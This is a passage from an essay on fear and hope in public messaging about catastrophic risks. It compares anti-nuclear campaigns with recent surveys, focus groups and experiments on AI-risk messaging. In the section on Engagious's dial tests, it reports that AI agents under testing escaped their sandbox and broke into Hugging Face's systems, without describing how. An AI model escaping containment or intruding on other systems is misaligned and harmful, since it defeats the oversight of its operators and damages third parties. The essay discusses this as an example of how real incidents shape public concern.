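Smaller studies are also hard to interpret. In *When Imagination Defies Television*, Steyaert (1985) predicted that the film would weaken people's intention to stop nuclear war because it frightened them without offering a clear remedy. After the film, student viewers felt more negative about nuclear weapons, while non-viewers unexpectedly became more favourable towards nuclear warfare. A University of Connecticut thesis, *Psychological responses to the threat of nuclear war*, found that watching had no effect, but that people were more likely to watch if they felt they had some control over political events. Those who felt they had the least control, whom activists worried about most, may therefore have been the least likely to see the film.

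The same thesis includes an experiment that addresses the question about bombing runs more directly. Participants received a message meant to frighten them, make them feel more effective or simply inform them, and the study then measured their political activism as well as their intentions. The frightening message made women more active and men less active. This is a reason to doubt that fear affects everyone the same way, but it is a single result, and later researchers would need to replicate it before campaigners wrote separate speeches for men and women.

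### Nuclear winter and a letter to Moscow

Three weeks before *The Day After* aired, the astronomer Carl Sagan introduced the public to nuclear winter in the Sunday magazine *Parade*. He and his colleagues had calculated that smoke and dust from burning cities could block most sunlight, freeze the land and kill crops far from any explosion. He admitted that the findings horrified him. He told readers that people tend to deny such dangers and urged them to resist doing so.

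Unlike the film, the article included a box headed "Something you can do", which suggested that readers write to Reagan and to the Soviet leader Yuri Andropov. *Parade* offered to deliver the letters. Powell rightly sees a "striking dissonance" between the size of the problem and that of the solution, but almost any action by one person looks tiny next to human extinction. The appeal's weaker point was response efficacy. Anyone could write the letters, but Sagan's readers had little reason to think they would change Andropov's plans. An account of how public pressure had helped to bring about the test ban would have given readers a better reason to write.

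Neither the article nor the film seems to have made Americans expect a nuclear war. The share who worried "a lot" was 59% in September 1983, after a Soviet jet shot down a Korean airliner, and 60% in December. Powell suggests that people may already have been too worried for more bad news to make much difference. Many also said they would not want to live through an all-out nuclear war, 53% in March 1982 and 63% in November 1985.

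A more recent study, *Understanding Americans' Perceptions* (2020), returns to how news affects people's sense of the nuclear danger. It starts from the theory that people learn from the media, officials and scientists about risks they have never experienced. Its researchers predicted that people who used more media would think a nuclear attack more likely. Such a relationship wouldn't show that the news worries people, because people who are already worried may follow the news more.

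An experiment could separate these explanations by randomly choosing who learns about nuclear winter. Some participants could read only about darkness and failed harvests, while others also read how earlier campaigns had influenced arms control. The researchers should then ask separately whether people think they could survive a war and whether citizens can help prevent one, because Hoegh's complaint about *On the Beach* concerned only survival. Finally, they could invite everyone to send a letter and count how many do.

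## Tests of fear and hope in messages about AI, and what carries over

The activists who gave bombing runs had to judge their speeches by watching the audience. People who warn about AI have a little more evidence, because researchers and campaign groups have tested some messages since 2023. Most of these tests compare one danger with another, such as lost jobs with human extinction. The most direct comparison of fear with hope comes from a master's dissertation.

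### A fearful, a hopeful and a mixed article

Johanna Roniger did the research at the University of Oxford and described it on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where people discuss how to do the most good. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to read one of three articles about AI. All three articles explained that AI was advancing rapidly and that future systems could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of human control. The fearful article discussed only the risks. The hopeful one highlighted promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope.

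| Outcome | Result |
|---|---|
| How great people thought the risk was | Highest after the fearful article, then the mixed one, then the hopeful one |
| Support for a federal agency to regulate AI | Higher than in the control group after all three articles, with no reliable difference between them |
| Support for a six-month pause in some AI development | The fearful article had the strongest effect |
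| Intention to read or talk about the risks | Slightly higher than in the control group after the fearful and hopeful articles |

The fearful article mainly changed how many people gave extreme ratings. It raised the share who gave the risk the highest rating from 2% to 9%, and cut the share who gave it the lowest rating to a third of the control group's. Readers found it less credible than the other articles, which probably limited its effect.

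Support for regulation was highest after the hopeful article. Roniger attributes this at least partly to readers' belief that regulation would be effective, and partly to the article's credibility. The first explanation would fit the health experiments in which fear appeals worked better when they explained that the recommended action works. But the hopeful article's lead could easily be due to chance. With about 300 people in each group, the margin of error on the effect size d is about ±0.16, so the experiment could not reliably detect a small difference between two articles.

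The comparison with the control group is more informative. Readers of the hopeful article supported regulation more than the control group did, even though the article said that others were already making promising efforts, which is partly reassurance. If this reassurance made them complacent about regulation, the effect was too small to cancel the article's other effects.

People who felt more hopeful were, however, less likely to support a pause. They may have been complacent, or they may have drawn a reasonable conclusion from what they had read, since someone who thinks a regulator could make AI safe has less reason to want a pause. So campaigners for regulation and campaigners for a pause might need different articles, even if they agree about the danger.

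The mixed article has the structure that many communicators recommend, but it had no clear advantage. It raised perceived risk less than the fearful article and did not reliably increase support for regulation more than either of the others. Roniger doesn't report that it made people more inclined to read or talk about the risks. In climate research, *Emotional Complexity Drives Collective Climate Action* is more encouraging about mixed feelings. In Goldwert and colleagues' megastudy, advocacy rose most after interventions that produced both negative emotions, such as anger, and positive ones, such as hope. Those interventions also differed in what they told people, so the mixture of feelings may not have caused the increase.

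Roniger's articles had the same problem. A commenter from the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that informs the public about such risks, pointed out that with only one article for each tone, something other than emotion could explain the results. For example, the hopeful article contained information about solutions that the fearful one lacked. Roniger had asked participants about their emotions partly to separate the effect of feelings from that of other differences between the articles. She calls the work "highly imperfect" and says she tested too many things without robust hypotheses. Lightspeed Grants supported the study.

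The survey seems to date from 2023, shortly after ChatGPT made AI a common topic of conversation. People have since had years to use such systems and read about what can go wrong, so a warning that seemed far-fetched then might seem more credible now. That would remove one of the fearful article's disadvantages, but researchers would have to repeat the experiment to find out.

### Extinction, jobs or electricity bills

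Campaigners also have to decide whether to talk about extinction at all. Tests of this question compare messages about different topics, so they cannot show whether a warning about extinction should end with hope.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2025 survey in which 1,063 Americans compared 18 short messages on six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and chose the most and the least compelling. The aim was to find out which messages would make people most likely to take an action such as signing a petition.

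Messages about jobs did best, and those about children also did well. Messages about existential risk came last overall and last or second to last in most groups, although 18- to 24-year-olds placed them fourth out of six.

Trippenbach and colleagues concluded that "existential risk is not an effective theme for engaging the public". Their method can't support such a strong claim, because it shows only which messages people prefer. For example, a message about jobs might persuade 21 people in 100 to sign a petition, and one about extinction might persuade 20. If almost everyone found the jobs message slightly more compelling, the extinction message would rank far below it despite winning nearly as many signatures. The study also lacked a control group that read no message, so the ranking doesn't show whether any of the messages made people more willing to act.

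People may also be wrong about what would move them, as forecasters were about the effects of climate messages on behaviour.

Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, and their co-authors work for Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. They want to mobilise the public on AI and think campaigns should start with everyday harms, which is a reason to look for similar results from other researchers.

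Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, also found that extinction ranked last among the AI harms it tested. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong by a technology founder, describes the lab's March 2026 trial. The lab had 3,467 British adults read about harms from AI and then measured their willingness to act. Environmental harms scored 100 on its index, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. The scores are relative, so 14 doesn't mean that 14% of readers were willing to act.

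The trial also included a real petition for AI regulation, which more than a quarter of participants signed. But that figure combines people who read about different harms, so it does not show whether those who read about extinction were less likely to sign.

The lab has links with environmental campaigning. In *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a Manifund proposal for similar experiments, the lab's director reports that its founder worked extensively with the climate group Extinction Rebellion and that its recent funders include the Climate Emergency Fund. The high score for environmental harms could still be right, but it would be more convincing if a team without such links found it too. Trippenbach and colleagues did not include the environment among their themes.

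People aren't always most willing to act on the danger that worries them most. According to Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!*, Social Change Lab found that autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat. But when the lab measured willingness to act, environmental harms came first. The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026) concluded from the first result that autonomous weapons were the most likely cause of protests, but that doesn't follow, given the second.

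Jobs are another example. In Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups, people cared deeply about losing their jobs but rarely saw this as a political matter, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy and found widespread pessimism about AI's effect on the labour market and considerable demand for government action. Yet they say AI has not strongly polarised politics in these countries.

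### Why extinction does badly

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people push away reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers unconnected to their own experience. They admit they have no direct evidence that any of this happens with messages about AI. Tannenbaum and colleagues also found no condition in which frightening messages reliably backfired, which is hard to reconcile with the claim about death.

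The LessWrong post adds that a story in which everyone dies leaves people feeling powerless. It attributes this idea to Trippenbach and colleagues, but powerlessness isn't one of their three reasons. Neither ranking tests whether such stories have this effect. People might ignore extinction because they feel helpless, because they don't believe it will happen, or because they have more pressing worries. Only helplessness would be a reason to add hope.

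The post also compares a PauseAI march in London with a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town. The march, in February 2026, drew about 300 people and was the group's biggest protest. The petition gathered over 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. Signing a petition takes less effort than going to a march, and residents of a small town can see that their council might listen to them, so the difference may have little to do with extinction.

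Campaigners also don't have to abandon one danger to talk about another. The post cites experiments by Hoes and Gilardi with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, in which stories about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about immediate harms. But someone who signs a petition about a data centre's use of water or electricity may be satisfied once it is built elsewhere. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger about everyday harms will lead to safety testing and independent audits that also protect against catastrophe. They accept that it could instead lead to chatbot parental controls that "pacify public concern" and achieve little else.

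### When science fiction became news

If people mainly doubt that a catastrophe could happen, a real incident might persuade them where a prediction did not. The research company Engagious had an unexpected chance to see this in the summer of 2026, while it was running dial tests. In these tests, people turn a dial as they listen to show how they react to each part of a message. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women took part in July and August.

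The July message said people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

By the August round, much more was publicly known about an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. AI agents that OpenAI was testing had escaped their sandbox, a computer environment meant to isolate them, and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of the incident. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. They no longer dismissed the future dangers as fearmongering.

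In Witte's terms, the incident probably changed people's sense of their susceptibility to the danger more than their sense of its severity. A hopeful ending would have had little effect while people still thought the danger was too unlikely to consider.

Engagious changed other lines along with the incident, which makes the incident's effect harder to isolate. It dropped a claim that AI makes people dumber and openly acknowledged that the danger sounds like Hollywood. It gives no group sizes and names no sponsor, and focus groups are usually small. Participants also reacted within minutes of hearing the story and may have cared less a week later, like Boyer's drivers who speed up again after passing an accident.

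Search data provide some independent support for the idea that events move people more than warnings. Trippenbach and colleagues found that Americans searched very little for "AI extinction" even after hundreds of experts signed a public statement about the risk in 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. But people search for many reasons, and a rise in searches doesn't show that they will act.

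### An evening at Harvard

Some people can also become more worried without a new incident. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports on a talk at Harvard University on 11 March 2026. The speaker was Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that argues against building superhuman AI. He spoke for about 13 minutes and then discussed the subject for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, who raised counterarguments. The audience then asked questions.

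About 180 people attended, and 89 answered the same anonymous questions before and after. On average, their estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most (61%) didn't change their answer. Those who knew less about the subject changed theirs more.

| Previous knowledge of the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change in percentage points |
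|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

We would expect this if a first warning has more effect than a later one on the same subject. But the groups are small, and only two of the self-described experts changed their answers. Kestin and Soares had no control group either. Some people may have given higher answers because they had just listened for an hour to a speaker who expected them to be worried.

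Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people who choose to attend a talk with such a title are unlikely to represent the public. Before the talk, 93% of the audience already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a July 2023 poll. Another survey in 2023 asked AI researchers a very similar question about the chance of extinction, and their median answer was 5%.

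The question also asked people to assume that AI companies would carry on largely without outside intervention. A person could answer 90% and still believe that governments could prevent the disaster, so a high answer doesn't imply fatalism. The event's organisers did not ask whether intervention would work or whether the audience planned to do anything. Their results show that some already worried people became more worried, but not whether this made them more active or more resigned.

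### How plausible the public finds the danger

Climate campaigners now face this problem less often because belief in climate change is already high, but many people are less sure what AI is. The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) included a pilot survey of 250 people to help find a usable definition before testing messages, because the institute's earlier research had shown that the public lacked a good grasp of what AI is or how it works.

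Nuclear war was easier to imagine than an AI catastrophe. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that *The Day After* could affect its audience because people knew what had happened to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and many still remembered the Second World War. They are partly right, since AI has not destroyed a city. But these memories were even fresher in the late 1960s, when hardly anyone campaigned against the bomb, so knowing that a catastrophe is possible isn't enough to keep people's attention on it.

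Polls give an unclear picture of how worried people are about losing control of AI. Trippenbach and colleagues write that in various polls about 60% of people have said they are concerned, and that this figure has held steady. The LessWrong post says that concern fell from 67% to 36% in two years. Both cite the Seismic Foundation, so the difference may come from how the poll questions were worded or from which answers the writers counted as concern. Trippenbach and colleagues also cite surveys in which most people considered an AI catastrophe unlikely. People can be concerned about something they consider unlikely, which may be why so many agree that preventing extinction should be a priority but do nothing about it.

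More recent polls show plenty of unease about AI, but mostly about dangers other than human extinction. In April 2026, Opinium surveyed 2,000 British adults for King's College London, and one in five thought that AI would destroy jobs fast enough to cause civil unrest (Compare the Cloud, *UK public fears AI will mostly benefit investors and large companies*, 2026). RAi UK (2026) concluded from a June survey of 2,055 British adults that people were becoming more cautious. Safe AI Campaign, which campaigns for regulation, reported in *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026) that almost two thirds of Australians said AI was moving too fast. Their main concerns were jobs, privacy and criminal misuse. These figures are not evidence that the public expects AI to wipe out humanity.

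### Whether rules would work

With AI, as with nuclear weapons, people have no personal choice comparable to cutting their emissions by taking the train instead of flying. Giving up chatbots doesn't make anyone much safer from a catastrophe. Almost all the actions campaigners recommend are political, so people need to believe that rules would reduce the danger and that public pressure could bring those rules about.

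Support for AI rules is high. The LessWrong post cites polls in which 89% of Britons wanted an independent regulator with real powers, and 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. But people may want a regulator without expecting it to succeed.

Engagious's participants had several such doubts. Some liberals thought companies would ignore the rules or the government would enforce them badly. One woman asked who was "regulating the regulators". Conservatives mistrusted bureaucracy, and some of the men worried that American rules would not restrain China. Most of those men supported a binding international agreement, so they had not ruled out every solution.

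The message that Engagious considered most compelling began with present problems, moved on to the Hugging Face attack and possible catastrophes, and ended with concrete demands, such as government testing of AI systems, compulsory reports of worrying incidents, and a "kill switch" for turning off AI in a crisis. Conservatives were more receptive to particular measures than to "more regulation" in general, perhaps because listeners can imagine how a kill switch might help but associate regulation with paperwork.

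Like the ending about coal plants, this one names something people could demand, but it does not explain why the measures would work or how citizens could get them passed. Engagious did not report testing the same warning without its ending, so nobody can tell how much the demands added.

A campaigner who only wants safety rules may not need to persuade people that AI could kill them. In July, participants supported six proposed measures whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. The same finding makes support for regulation a poor measure of whether an alarming message has worked.

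Polls of this kind rarely include a question about whether ordinary people could make the government act. The clearest examples of people succeeding are local. According to the LessWrong post, community opposition stalled more than $156 billion in planned data centre construction in 2025 and blocked or delayed another $130 billion in the first three months of 2026. A message could cite these victories to show that people like the reader have won before, as the successful climate intervention did with the Sunrise Movement's campaign.

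An honest message would have to acknowledge the limits of this comparison. A town can refuse to let a company build there, but the company can build somewhere else, and no town can decide how carefully the company tests a new model. The post also cites a study of almost 1,800 policy questions in which the views of average American citizens had almost no independent effect on what the government did. The post's author replies that money has most influence while an issue is obscure, and that politicians listen to voters once the issue can decide elections. That is plausible, but data centre protests alone can't show that it applies to dangerous AI models.

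### Whom people trust

Some of the loudest warnings about AI come from people who sell it. The reaction of Engagious's conservatives suggests that campaigners should not rely on these warnings being more credible, even though the executives who give them seem to be speaking against their own interests. Some listeners may suspect that a company which calls its product dangerous is advertising how powerful it is, or wonder why its head goes on building it.

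In the Seismic Foundation's survey of five countries in June 2025, 42% of people thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33% thought they did. According to a figure cited in the LessWrong post, 84% of Britons worry that the government cares more about the technology industry than about public safety.

Distrust can make people more active or make them think that acting is pointless. In a possible example from Diffusion's *UK AI Compass*, worried voters leaving the Labour Party were moving towards Reform UK, a right-wing populist party, if they had given up on the system, and towards the Greens if they thought it could still work. Voters have many reasons to change parties, so AI may explain little of this. But the split shows why a message that makes people angrier at AI companies will not necessarily lead them to write to their representatives.

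In the Social Change Lab trial, anger was the only emotion that predicted action. This fits Sandman and Valenti's advice to antinuclear campaigners, but people who were already angry about technology companies may have been more willing to sign a petition. An experiment would have to make some people angrier to test whether anger itself leads to action.

### Promised cures and useful chatbots

AI companies make promises much like those that officials once made for the peaceful atom, and one might expect these to reassure people too.

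So far, many people don't seem to believe optimistic claims about AI. Engagious also tested an optimistic message that opposed the one about safety. Participants doubted its claims about rapid improvements in health, food production and the economy, and did not accept that AI would solve its own energy problem. In the King's College London survey, 17% of the public thought that AI would create at least as many jobs as it displaced, compared with 48% of employers. *More fear than hope* (Simperl, 2026) reports from the same research that 30% of men and 18% of women considered AI positive for humanity.

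Engagious was looking for a persuasive case for safety rules, though, so a company might write a better advertisement for AI. People may also find benefits they already enjoy more reassuring than promises. The claim that AI makes people dumber failed in July because participants who used AI did not think it was doing so to them. Nuclear electricity felt no different to most people from any other electricity, but someone who uses a chatbot every day can compare a warning about AI with her own experience.

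Still, people who like using AI can worry about it. Trippenbach and colleagues identify a group they call "Tech-Positive Urbanites", who use AI eagerly and trust it more than average, but worry acutely about its risks, especially to their jobs, and join protests more often than most people. If this group is typical of enthusiastic users, experiencing AI's benefits won't necessarily make people complacent.

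### A possible test ban moment

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. According to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), it is voluntary and legally unenforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding".

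News of the accord is a reassurance message, and it could affect campaigns against dangerous AI as the test ban treaty affected the campaign against nuclear weapons. People who were about to write to Congress might decide they no longer need to.

The accord may bring less relief than the test ban did in 1963. The test ban was binding and reduced the fallout that had frightened parents, whereas the accord does not remove any danger that people can see. It also depends on companies whose motives many people distrust, and it lacks several measures that Engagious's participants supported, such as testing by the government. An auditor may do little to reassure those who asked who would regulate the regulators.

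But the accord might draw attention away from the issue. Journalists could treat the matter as settled, and politicians who don't want to pass a law could say that the companies have already agreed to behave. Most people will not read the accord to find out whether anyone can enforce it. Trippenbach and colleagues' warning about symbolic measures that pacify the public also applies here, even if the audits turn out to be useful.

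All the polls and focus groups described above took place before the accord, so none of them can show whether it made people feel safer. Pollsters could repeat an earlier question, but a fall in concern would not by itself show relief, since people might have become interested in something else. They would also need to ask whether people had heard of the accord, whether they thought it would work, and whether they thought Congress still needed to act.

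An experiment would give a clearer answer. Everyone would read the same account of the Hugging Face attack. One group would read nothing else, a second would also read that the companies had signed the accord, and a third would read all of this and that the accord is unenforceable and Congress could make outside audits compulsory. The researchers would offer to deliver letters from participants to their representatives and count how many people in each group wrote one. If fewer people wrote in the second group than in the first, news of the accord would have made people complacent. If at least as many wrote in the third group as in the first, campaigners could report the good news without losing support, if they also explained what remained to be done.
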